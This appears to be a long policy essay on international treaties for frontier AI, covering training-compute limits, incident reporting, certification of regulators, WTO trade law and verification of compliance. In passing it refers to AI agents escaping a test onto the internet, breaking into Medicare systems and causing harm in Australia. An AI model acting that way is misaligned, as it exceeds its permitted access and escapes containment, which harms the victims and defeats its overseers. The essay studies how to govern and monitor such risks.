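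Common standards save work by letting governments share the testing of AI systems, which matters most to those with few people who can test a frontier model. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, points out that a developer may have to go through two assessments if one country classes its system as low risk and another as high risk. The paper also warns that expensive standards can shut out small companies and companies from poorer countries.

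Using these four factors, Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from international rules in five areas: oversight of companies that provide computing power, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, and content provenance (ways to show where a text or image came from). They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias, and the distribution of chips. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper, concludes that states should handle these last four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

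Common rules also have drawbacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a loss of sovereignty, fewer chances to try different rules, and long negotiations among countries with different priorities. Trying different rules is especially valuable because nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If California's reporting deadline turns out badly, New York can learn from it, but a mistake in a treaty affects all parties until they agree to correct it.

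### Four proposals

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, which aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that is better than people at all mental tasks. MIRI's *Summary* describes the agreement's fifteen articles. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty of Scholefield and colleagues would let development continue under supervision. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national licensing, which an International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise, and a Secure Chips Agreement. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, proposes a looser set of arrangements.

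In the table, a dash means that the proposal's own summary sets no specific rule on the subject.

| Subject | MIRI | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield | The Indian Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10²² | Oversight above a compute threshold, with power to pause | Risk assessment and prior approval | Binding national law |
| Tests before release | Only tests for updating the training limits | Audits of models | Release gates | Required above agreed capability thresholds |
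| Weight security | Security standards for monitored data centres | Audits of information security | — | — |
| Open release | — | — | — | — |
| Chips and cloud | Larger clusters only in monitored data centres; tracking of chips | — | Reports on data-centre use; chips agreement | Compute monitoring for the most capable systems |
| Incident reports | Duty to share relevant findings; protection for whistleblowers | — | — | Mandatory across borders |
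| Research | Some banned, some monitored | — | — | — |
| Transfers to non-parties | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | — | Controls on advanced chips | — |
| Access and benefit sharing | An incentive to join, not a duty | — | — | — |
| Military use | No exemption | Ideally covered | — | — |

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also want constraints on development as well as deployment, and they want others to be able to verify and independently audit those constraints.

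### Training and release

MIRI's proposed agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Training GPT-4 took about 21 times the proposed limit. Post-training, which shapes a finished model's behaviour, would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to hand over its code, data and compute estimate and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $21,000, which means many university projects would need approval from two rival governments. The agreement's technical body could authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medicine.

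Belfield, like Scholefield and colleagues, would let developers train large models if they pass an assessment. Both proposals differ from MIRI's mainly on whether a regulator can judge a frontier model well enough to approve it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, including regulators and international standards bodies, so nobody could have good grounds for licensing one. They would rather set the limit too low than find out afterwards that it was too high.

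Current tests are weak, which supports MIRI's caution but doesn't show that 10²⁴ FLOP is the right limit. Millions of people already use models that took far more compute to train. MIRI would let people keep using those models, since the aim is to prevent more capable ones. A government that isn't convinced that superintelligence is close, or that it would be catastrophic, would see little reason to give up new models only slightly better than the ones it has.

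Release tests matter less in MIRI's plan because there would be no new frontier models to release. Its technical body could still test models to decide whether to change the training limits, and would normally keep the details secret. The other three proposals rely on tests or approval before release. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers should require such tests, along with independent audits, for access to their combined markets.

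None of the four summaries has a separate rule for releasing model weights openly. Most conditions on a release stop working once the weights are public, so a treaty should probably require a separate decision before they are published. It should also specify what happens to models that are already public, which MIRI's limits on new training would leave in circulation.

MIRI's plan is also the only one of the four that would restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, though that is still many more than the 150 people in Luan's remark.

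### Weights, chips and outsiders

Securing model weights is a strong candidate for a common rule. If one party lets a developer keep its weights on a badly protected server, a thief can get around every other party's release rules. Scholefield and colleagues propose that auditors check developers' security, while MIRI proposes security standards for monitored data centres. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent theft, but they don't bear all the harm it could do to other countries.

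MIRI would require owners to move any cluster of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The H200 is about as fast at calculations, so the 16 H200s on which a user ran Kimi K3 would be at the limit. A business with that setup would have to move its computers if it added a third machine to serve more customers, even if it never trained a model.

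Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a different approach, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models for about ten years. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict some of the operations needed for training. Businesses could keep using AI, and inspectors would not have to work out what every new chip was doing.

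But data centres already contain many chips that can train models. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips could be enough to train a dangerous model even if the parties controlled every new one perfectly. The parties would therefore also have to find the existing chips, and they could not rely on owners to declare them, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some.

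Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits from international rules on who gets chips, which weakens the case for including chips in a treaty. One likely reason is that the few governments that control the supply can already restrict sales without a treaty. The same study found strong benefits from international oversight of companies that rent out computing power, since a developer refused in one country can go to another. A first treaty might therefore require cloud companies to check large customers and leave chip sales to existing export controls.

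Rules on transfers to non-parties stop a state from doing better outside the treaty than inside it. The Montreal Protocol forbids its parties to trade in the chemicals it controls with states that haven't joined. MIRI and Belfield would restrict chip transfers in a similar way. Their summaries contain no equivalent rule for model weights or hosted access, so a party could deny a data centre in a non-party state the chips to train a model while a company on the party's territory sent it a finished model.

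A trade ban also affects states that have no interest in building frontier AI. A poor country might stay outside the treaty because it can't afford the agency the treaty requires, and then lose access to chips for its hospitals and universities. An exemption for small purchases would help, although smugglers could also use it.

### Accidents

An international duty to report incidents is easier to defend than most of the other rules because it doesn't require governments to agree on how dangerous AI is, and the reports would give them information to settle that question. The Indian Express calls for mandatory cross-border reporting, LaForge and Orr call for common monitoring, and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) calls for collective monitoring and agreed crisis procedures. The hotline that Lee welcomes would connect the American and Chinese governments in an emergency,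 but it wouldn't require companies to report anything to the Australian government.

Nuclear safety has a close precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention on early notification. If a nuclear accident may spread significant radiation to another country, the state where it happened must immediately notify the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The World Health Organization's rules similarly require governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

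A frontier AI treaty could require developers to alert their own government and any affected government at the same time. If a company could report only to its own government, it would depend on officials there to pass the message on. The first alert could briefly state which systems the AI agents reached, what they took or changed, whether they are still active, and whom to call. A fuller report could follow after the company investigates.

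OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August. Counted from that date, New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the company sent its email. An earlier email might still have gone unread, so each party would also need to name an office that answers at any hour.

A deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public two days after its monitoring raised an alarm. The main delay came earlier, when OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing. A useful treaty would also require developers to monitor agents during tests, and would start the deadline when a company should reasonably have noticed a problem.

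If parties had to report only actual damage, the agents' first escape onto the internet in May would not have counted. A duty to report near misses would have covered it and might have led to better containment before July. But near misses are common in software, so regulators might receive thousands of trivial reports.

A common scale could help them sort the reports. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international risk classification modelled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. The nuclear scale runs from 0 to 7, and each step up is roughly ten times as severe. It counts failed safety barriers as well as harm to people, which would suit cases where agents escape from a test and do modest damage. But AI has no measurement comparable to a radiation dose, so at first the levels would depend mostly on judgement.

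Companies have reasonable objections to reporting. Attackers could use a detailed report to repeat a break-in, and victims might use it in court. If penalties are high, a developer may also avoid investigating too closely. Parties could restrict the technical details to security agencies, publish summaries later, and punish concealment more severely than the incident itself. Intelligence services would probably still withhold some reports.

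Once a government knows about the damage, it still has to settle who pays for it, which is the question Vöneky raised. Older treaties offer two models. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, the state that launches an object pays for any damage it does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and eventually received C$3 million. The main nuclear liability treaties instead make the plant's operator pay.

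The nuclear liability model seems to fit AI better, because private companies run the systems and can buy insurance. But insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe, and the operator of an open-weight model may be an anonymous criminal. Liability also does not deter accidents large enough to bankrupt the company. It would usefully supplement limits on dangerous systems but could not replace them.

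### Armed forces and intelligence agencies

Governments are likely to use frontier AI for some of its most dangerous purposes, such as attacking power grids or controlling weapons. A treaty that exempts governments would not cover these uses. It would also give developers a way to avoid its rules, because a model trained under a defence contract may be much the same as one trained for an app.

The argument for a military exemption is that the states that matter most may not join without one. Armed forces don't want rivals to inspect their computers or learn where they keep them. A government may also suspect that others will cheat and that obeying the treaty would therefore leave it weaker. The Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act both include such exemptions.

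Negotiations on military AI have been slow even on narrower questions. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the UN's debate to a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council about weapons that choose their own targets. Efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on such weapons recently suffered another setback. Adding these weapons to a frontier AI treaty would bring the old disputes into it, although many autonomous weapons don't need a frontier model.

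States have sometimes agreed to limit a single use of AI. The Korea Times notes that in November 2024 the United States and China agreed that they should not delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Neither government had to disclose its models or accept inspections, which probably made agreement easier but also means that neither can check whether the other complies.

Nuclear inspections offer a possible compromise on military AI. A state that has promised not to build nuclear weapons may arrange with the IAEA to withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection to power a submarine, but it still may not use the material in a bomb. An AI treaty could similarly require armed forces to obey the limits on training, protect their model weights and contain their tests, while leaving most questions about use in war to other negotiations. Inspectors would need to know how much compute a military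 data centre uses, but not which targets its models analyse. Some governments would refuse to share even that, because the size and location of a data centre are military information.

A military exemption would weaken some treaties more than others. Accident reporting by companies and tests before public release would still be useful if armies were exempt. A ban on training would not work, because governments could continue the same projects in military laboratories. MIRI's proposal therefore can't exempt armed forces without giving up its main purpose, and its summary contains no such exemption. A treaty limited to commercial releases could begin with a military exemption, but it would then be misleading to describe it as a limit on the most dangerous AI.

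### Access for poorer states

States without frontier developers would give up some freedom under a treaty and may reasonably expect something in return. Dennis, Manning and Clare think the economic and social benefits of advanced AI may not be widely shared by default (*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025). According to The Korea Times, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else.

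The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) includes a bargain of this kind. States that renounce nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties able to help them should do so. The parties to the Montreal Protocol went further in 1990 by agreeing on a fund through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to replace the chemicals the protocol restricts.

A frontier AI treaty could offer hosted access to models, computing time, chips, money or training for officials, each with different risks. If somebody used a Kenyan hospital's account to attack computers, the provider could block the account, but nobody could easily take back model weights or a large number of chips.

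A treaty that spread the means to train frontier models could create the competitors it was meant to prevent. Nuclear cooperation has carried a similar risk. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, which India promised to use peacefully. India, which had not joined the NPT, then used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

Hosted access is therefore safer for the supplier, but it leaves the recipient dependent, as the order on Anthropic's models showed. A guarantee would also have to specify which model, how much use and at what price. If a treaty promised only "appropriate access", a provider could comply by offering an old model with a tiny allowance. Since companies own the models, a government would have to buy access for poorer states or make it a condition of the company's licence.

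Scher and colleagues would encourage states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions and visa bans as a fallback. Leading states would find such an offer easier to accept than a legal duty, but they could withdraw it once the others had signed. Other states would therefore probably be better off with a modest guarantee than a generous offer that could be withdrawn. The guarantee could start with hosted tools for finding security flaws and help with testing models, since both also make the supplier's own networks safer.

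### What states would keep

Copyright can mostly stay out of the treaty. The usual harm is lost income, which courts can compensate, and states already have copyright treaties and a UN agency for intellectual property. Countries still disagree about whether a developer may train a model on books without permission. Japan's law is permissive, while the EU lets rights holders opt out of much commercial data mining, so developers could move their training to countries with looser rules.

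Employment is a similar case. An American model may replace workers in Manila, but the Philippine government decides their unemployment benefits, retraining and protection against dismissal. A common rule would have to fit countries with very different wages and welfare systems. States that want international labour standards can negotiate them at the International Labour Organization, where unions and employers also have votes.

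Data privacy and bias depend heavily on local law too. An Indian regulator may need to check whether a hiring system discriminates by caste, while an American one looks first at race and sex. They can share methods without agreeing on a single definition of fairness. A company that sells the same system in both countries would have to pass two tests, but a common test that suited neither country would be a bigger problem.

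Rules on what a model may output would be even harder to agree on. China's tests require models to refuse requests that could help subvert the state, and the same rule in the United States would probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. Negotiators who tried to combine the two systems would end up with a rule that is too vague to have any effect or one that spreads censorship to other countries. Most governments would rather set these rules themselves.

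There are exceptions where content crosses borders and states already agree on the aim. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes compatible methods for tracing AI-generated content, because a label that works in only one country is of little use once a video spreads abroad. It would also standardise joint investigations and the exchange of evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Police could use such rules against fraud or child abuse material without states having to agree on which opinions to ban. States could adopt all of these rules without deciding whether a frontier model may be built, so a separate agreement would be enough.

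Subjects that belong together may still end up in different treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts MIRI's main controls in one text but predicts that states will divide them among several. A government could then accept rules on incident reporting immediately and take longer to decide on chips or research. But it could also join only the treaties it liked. Poorer states might accept the limits on training and then find that richer states had not joined the treaty on access.

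## How could one country's approval count in another?

When a frontier model is developed and used across several countries, each country's government could claim the right to regulate it. For example, a company might train a model in country A and store the weights in country B. A data centre in country C might then run the model for a hospital in country D, which uses it over the internet to summarise patient records.

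A treaty could let each importing state decide for itself, or it could have states accept one another's tests, which is called mutual recognition. A third option is jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a state's AI regulation meets a common standard, so that other states can rely on what its regulator approves.

| Country | Each importer approves | Mutual recognition of tests | Jurisdictional certification |
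|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | Applies its own law on training, if it has one | Tests the model and shares the results | Licenses the developer and the model |
| B (storage) | Approves the arrival of the weights | Accepts A's results, checks the site's security | Licenses the site if it is a large data centre |
| C (serving) | Approves the weights and their use | Accepts A's results, checks the data centre | Licenses the data centre |
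| D (use) | Approves the service for local users | Accepts A's results, decides whether they are good enough | Checks that A, B and C have certificates |

### Approval by every importer

If each importer decides, no government has to trust another, and D can refuse a model that the other three accepted. But if 50 states each examined 15 new models a year, roughly the number that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier, they would carry out 750 assessments, many of them repeating the same tests. Each developer would also have to give 50 governments close access to its model, and its secrets could leak from any of them.

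An importer may not get that access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed the request in October. If the report is right, even a close ally with experienced testers needed Washington's goodwill for early access. A small agency in D would probably have to wait for the public version.

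### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, A's testers examine the model once and the other three countries use the results. D could check A's test report against its own limits, or it could simply accept A's approval. The second option saves D more work but lets officials in A decide whether a hospital in D may use the model. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements of the second kind, under which a system certified in one region could operate in another if it met a shared baseline.

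So far, governments have few comparable tests to recognise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that companies mostly check themselves, and that governments name kinds of test without saying what result is good enough. Tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do appeared only twice in the sample. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that without standard methods, others struggle to verify or reproduce the evidence. If A's testers gave the model five attempts at each hacking task and D's testers would have given it fifty, D can't tell from A's report whether the model would have passed D's own tests.

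Some certificates are already used across borders, but they cover less than D needs to know. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate under it shows that the organisation has an audited process for dealing with AI risks, but does not show whether a particular system is safe or lawful. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) therefore proposes that assessors issue two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product. Even both certificates might not be enough if D were in the EU. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds that international standards leave gaps on copyright, fundamental rights and systemic risk that European standards have to fill.

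A few governments have begun preparatory work. In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, according to their statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A month later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format.

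That would make test results easier to compare, but none of the signatories promised to accept another country's approval. The declaration refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government can still choose its own. BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

Even with better tests, incentives would still be a problem. A collects taxes from the developer and its staff, while D bears part of the risk. If other countries must accept A's results, A can attract developers by being lenient. D therefore needs to know whether A's regulator does its job.

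### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or models, on behalf of all countries. Its rules would not cover AI built directly for armed forces and intelligence services.

The organisation and national regulators would first agree on a minimum standard, which each state would put into its own law. Trager and colleagues suggest that states issue three kinds of licence. The first would be for each model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developer would have to describe the data, training method and hardware in advance. The second would be for companies that train large models, and would depend on their security and record. The third would be for data centres with more than perhaps 1,000 advanced chips, which could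 not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

Auditors from the organisation would then examine the state's regulator. They would check whether the state had adopted the rules and could enforce them, probably against a list of results that a working system should achieve. A state that passed would get a certificate, which it would keep only as long as it met the standard.

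Certified states would enforce the system by outlawing imports of AI products with any part of their supply chain in an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips and models to those states.

In the example, A would license the developer and the model, C would license its data centre, and D would only have to check certificates. B's storage site is harder to cover because it needs disks rather than AI chips, so it could fall below the 1,000-chip threshold even though a thief could steal the model's weights from it. Its security would then depend mainly on the conditions in the developer's licence from A. If B lost its certificate, D might have to cut off the hospital although the model had not changed, unless the treaty gave the developer time to move the weights.

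Leading states would like this arrangement mainly because it keeps their developers' training methods secret from the international auditors, who would see only how A's regulator works. The regulator itself would check how the developer trains its models. But some standards are hard to write without knowing the latest methods. To set a sensible compute threshold, for example, the organisation has to know roughly how efficient training has become. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, though they accept that this would be less persuasive to others.

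Many states could not afford a regulator able to supervise a frontier developer. The organisation could inspect companies for them, and the home state would still impose any penalties. This would help C if it had one large data centre and only a few officials.

Trager and colleagues would also consider certifying only states that bar trade with uncertified ones. Normally each state is tempted to leave the unpopular work of punishing a rule-breaker to others. If a state lost its own certificate for trading with an uncertified one, enforcement would be the default. But if a very large market left, the others would have to stop trading with it or weaken the rule, and the scheme could unravel.

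### Planes, ships and banks

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and banking. Aviation has become a popular comparison. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in September 2026 that AI might eventually need a regime like aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that aviation is a better model than nuclear weapons because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

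The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. It can't ground a plane, but states can act on its standards. China recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of other countries' regulators. In May 2021 it found Mexico's regulator below standard, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023. States also help one another meet the standards. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials.

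Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. ICAO's general safety audits can explain at most part of this improvement, because they only began in 1999 and better engines, radar and training also contributed.

Aviation also shows how mutual recognition can fail. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and other regulators largely relied on its work. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the plane first, and the FAA was among the last major regulators to follow. The European regulator then reviewed the plane itself before letting it fly again. An AI treaty would similarly need to let D stop relying on A at once when something goes wrong.

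In shipping, the state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for its safety certificates, and inspectors in foreign ports can check and detain the ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, sets the standards and audits the states. Port inspections are important because owners can choose their flag, and many register in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands. The tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999, flew Malta's flag, had valid certificates from an Italian company and was carrying oil for a French one. The EU responded with stricter port inspections and a faster phase-out of single-hulled tankers.

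Medium and large oil spills from tankers fell from nearly 80 a year in the 1970s to about six in the 2010s. Inspections were again only part of the reason, since double hulls and liability laws helped.

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, without a treaty, to combat money laundering. Officials from other countries review a state's laws and rate results, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. States with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks then treat their payments with more suspicion. The United Arab Emirates spent almost two years on the grey list before reforms got it removed in February 2024.

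FATF counted 76% of countries as complying with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But that figure mainly measures whether states have the right laws and institutions, and nobody knows how much money criminals launder. An AI auditor could face the same difficulty. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that technical evaluation was a common weakness, so a state could have a good statute and a new agency but nobody able to test a frontier model.

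Trager and colleagues use these precedents to support their own scheme, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the audits. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties were much more likely to achieve their aims if they had a trade component. This is encouraging, although governments may attach trade penalties mostly to treaties they already intend to take seriously.

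### A model can change overnight

The largest difference between a frontier model and an aircraft is how quickly each changes. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing still builds versions of it. Regulators have years to study a new version, and they must approve any significant change to the design. A developer can update a hosted model in an afternoon without the hospital in D noticing. If an assessment takes 60 days and the developer updates the model every 30, the developer will have replaced each version before the regulator approves it.

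A developer can often change what an approved system can do without changing its weights. It might connect the model to a web browser and a command line, remove a filter, or let it work for a day without supervision. The system could then do far more damage, but the digital fingerprint of its weights would stay the same. A trivial correction to the weights, however, would change the fingerprint. The treaty would therefore have to define when a system is still the one that country A approved.

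The EU has a rule for AI systems that change after approval, though it applies to "high-risk" uses such as recruitment rather than to frontier models as such. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes its three parts: an assessment before the system goes on the market, monitoring afterwards, and a check for "substantial modifications". A provider needs a new assessment after a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A similar rule for frontier AI could let a developer fix spelling mistakes freely but require new tests before it gave the model new tools. The developer would have to make the first judgment about the many updates in between.

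The comparison also fails in other ways. A ship has to unload in a port, where an inspector can board it, but people in D can reach a banned model through a VPN. An agent can also do harm in a country where nobody offers it to users, as OpenAI's did in Australia, and D can't refuse a system that nobody asks it to admit. Governments also compete over AI, whereas none gains when a rival's airliners crash. Trager and colleagues expect some governments to see audits as a chance to learn what a rival's companies can do.

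### Certificates that software can check

Some of the trouble with updates comes from treating approval as a document that officials issue once. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each use of a system in each jurisdiction. The certificate would state what the system may do, which conditions and version of the rules apply, when the approval expires, and whether a regulator has revoked it. A digital signature would show who issued it, and a digital fingerprint of the evidence would reveal any later tampering.

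A regulator would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and rules), effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would approve the system only if every score reached the required minimum. In safety-critical settings, such as hospitals, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the minimum. Suppose D's minimum for hospitals is 70 and the system scores 85, 80, 90, 74 and 88. If the 74, for human control, has a margin of six points either way, its lower end is 68, so D refuses the system even though all five scores are above 70.

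Two of the formula's scales would have to be reversed. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so a higher number should be worse, yet the rule requires a high score. The same is true of effects on third parties. A bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure alignment on a scale of 100, and a signature can't make a weak test more reliable.

The certificate would still be useful with much simpler contents. The hospital's software could check it at every connection, much as a browser checks a website's certificate, and stop sending records within minutes if A withdrew its approval. The certificate could also limit the approval to the data centre in C. But the hospital can't see the weights, so it would have to trust the operator in C to run the version named on the certificate.

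### Shutting uncertified models out

Market exclusion works best when the market is large and has alternatives. If D provides 1% of the developer's revenue, the company may leave rather than accept expensive conditions. A group of countries that provides 30% has much more influence.

Carrying out the threat would hurt the country that made it, though. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers can't realistically build frontier models and will need to import them. He expects that without these imports, their companies would lose ground to foreign rivals, their officials would struggle with a flood of AI-generated paperwork, and their defences would fall behind attackers who use stolen or open models. Leicht also co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies, and having the best model may matter less for many tasks than he suggests. But a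 government that bars every leading model clearly hurts itself more than one that bars a single model and keeps three certified competitors.

Indirect imports are harder still to police. Trager and colleagues propose banning goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car which model wrote its braking software, so the importer would have to keep records of every AI tool its suppliers used. A first version of the ban would probably have to cover only hosted access, model weights and products with a model built in.

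### What trade law allows

A bar could break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which limit how its members discriminate against one another's goods and services. If D and A are both parties to the AI treaty, they can largely settle this between themselves. A complaint from a WTO member that hasn't joined the treaty would be harder to resolve.

Trager and colleagues think the bar would be lawful in principle. The WTO agreements on goods and services both let a state take measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as it doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a cover for protectionism. WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Protecting people from catastrophic AI would be an important aim, but D would also have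 to show that the bar reduces the danger, which would be difficult if its citizens could download an equivalent open-weight model.

Hosted access is most naturally classed as a service, so D's duties would depend partly on whether it has promised to open its market for computer services. A close precedent is Antigua's complaint about the American ban on foreign online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown it applied the ban evenly, because one of its laws appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. D would have the same difficulty defending a ban on uncertified foreign models if its own developers were releasing untested ones.

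The agreement on technical standards favours rules based on international standards, but it covers goods, such as a medical device with a model inside, rather than hosted services. For a standard to count as international, the body that sets it must be open to all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection agreement as an international standard because countries could join it only by invitation. Standards set by a small group of AI powers could be rejected for the same reason. The services agreement similarly requires states that recognise each other's approvals to give other states an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join.

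The most relevant case for jurisdictional certification concerns a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body objected, partly because the ban kept out even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then made serious efforts to negotiate and accepted foreign programmes that were comparable in effectiveness to its own. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules.

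A bar on uncertified AI would have the same weakness if it excluded a well-tested model only because its home regulator had failed an audit. The treaty could let the developer apply for individual approval, which would make the bar easier to defend. But individual approval would bring back tests of single companies and give their governments less reason to seek certification.

D could also invoke national security. The agreements allow a state to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges can check whether such a situation exists. The United States maintains that each state decides this for itself. A ban on a model that had attacked D's power grid might qualify, but a permanent bar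 on ordinary office assistants probably would not.

Even a clear ruling might not settle the dispute. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so a government that loses before a panel can often leave the case unresolved by appealing. This protects D from an adverse ruling, but also means D could not rely on the WTO if A retaliated with tariffs.

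## Could parties check that others obey the rules?

Country D can rely on a certificate from country A only if A's developers follow the rules behind it. A's regulator may be lenient or deceived, or A's government may be running a secret project. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that states may be unable to reach an agreement unless each can tell whether the others are complying.

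### What inspectors would have to establish

A limit on training compute is the easiest rule to check from outside, because large training runs need big data centres, which are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their heat, and electricity companies know how much power they draw. Inspectors can use this evidence to choose which buildings to visit, but not to determine what the chips are calculating. Ansari notes that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way.

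It is harder to check that a company offers only the model that passed its tests, because a data centre running the approved model looks just like one running a different model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest re-running a random sample of the work on computers that the inspectors trust. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, a sample of 300 answers would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The check works only if the provider's log is complete and the approved model gives nearly the same answer when re-run, which small differences between chips can prevent. Inspectors would also see what users had asked, unless software made the comparison for them.

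Rules on securing model weights are the hardest to verify. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, whereas a theft of plutonium leaves a measurable shortfall. Inspectors can check who has access to the servers, hire hackers to test the defences, and ask employees whether the company follows its own security rules, but they can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Inspections also add to the risk of theft, because an inspector who gets close to the weights could steal them.

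### Sixteen chips or ten thousand

At the speed assumed earlier, about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 16 would take about 50 years.

The table gives the times for other numbers of chips, for 10²⁵ FLOP and for 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. The last column summarises how Scher and colleagues rate the chances of finding a cluster of each size.

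| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | Hard below about this size |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | With difficulty |

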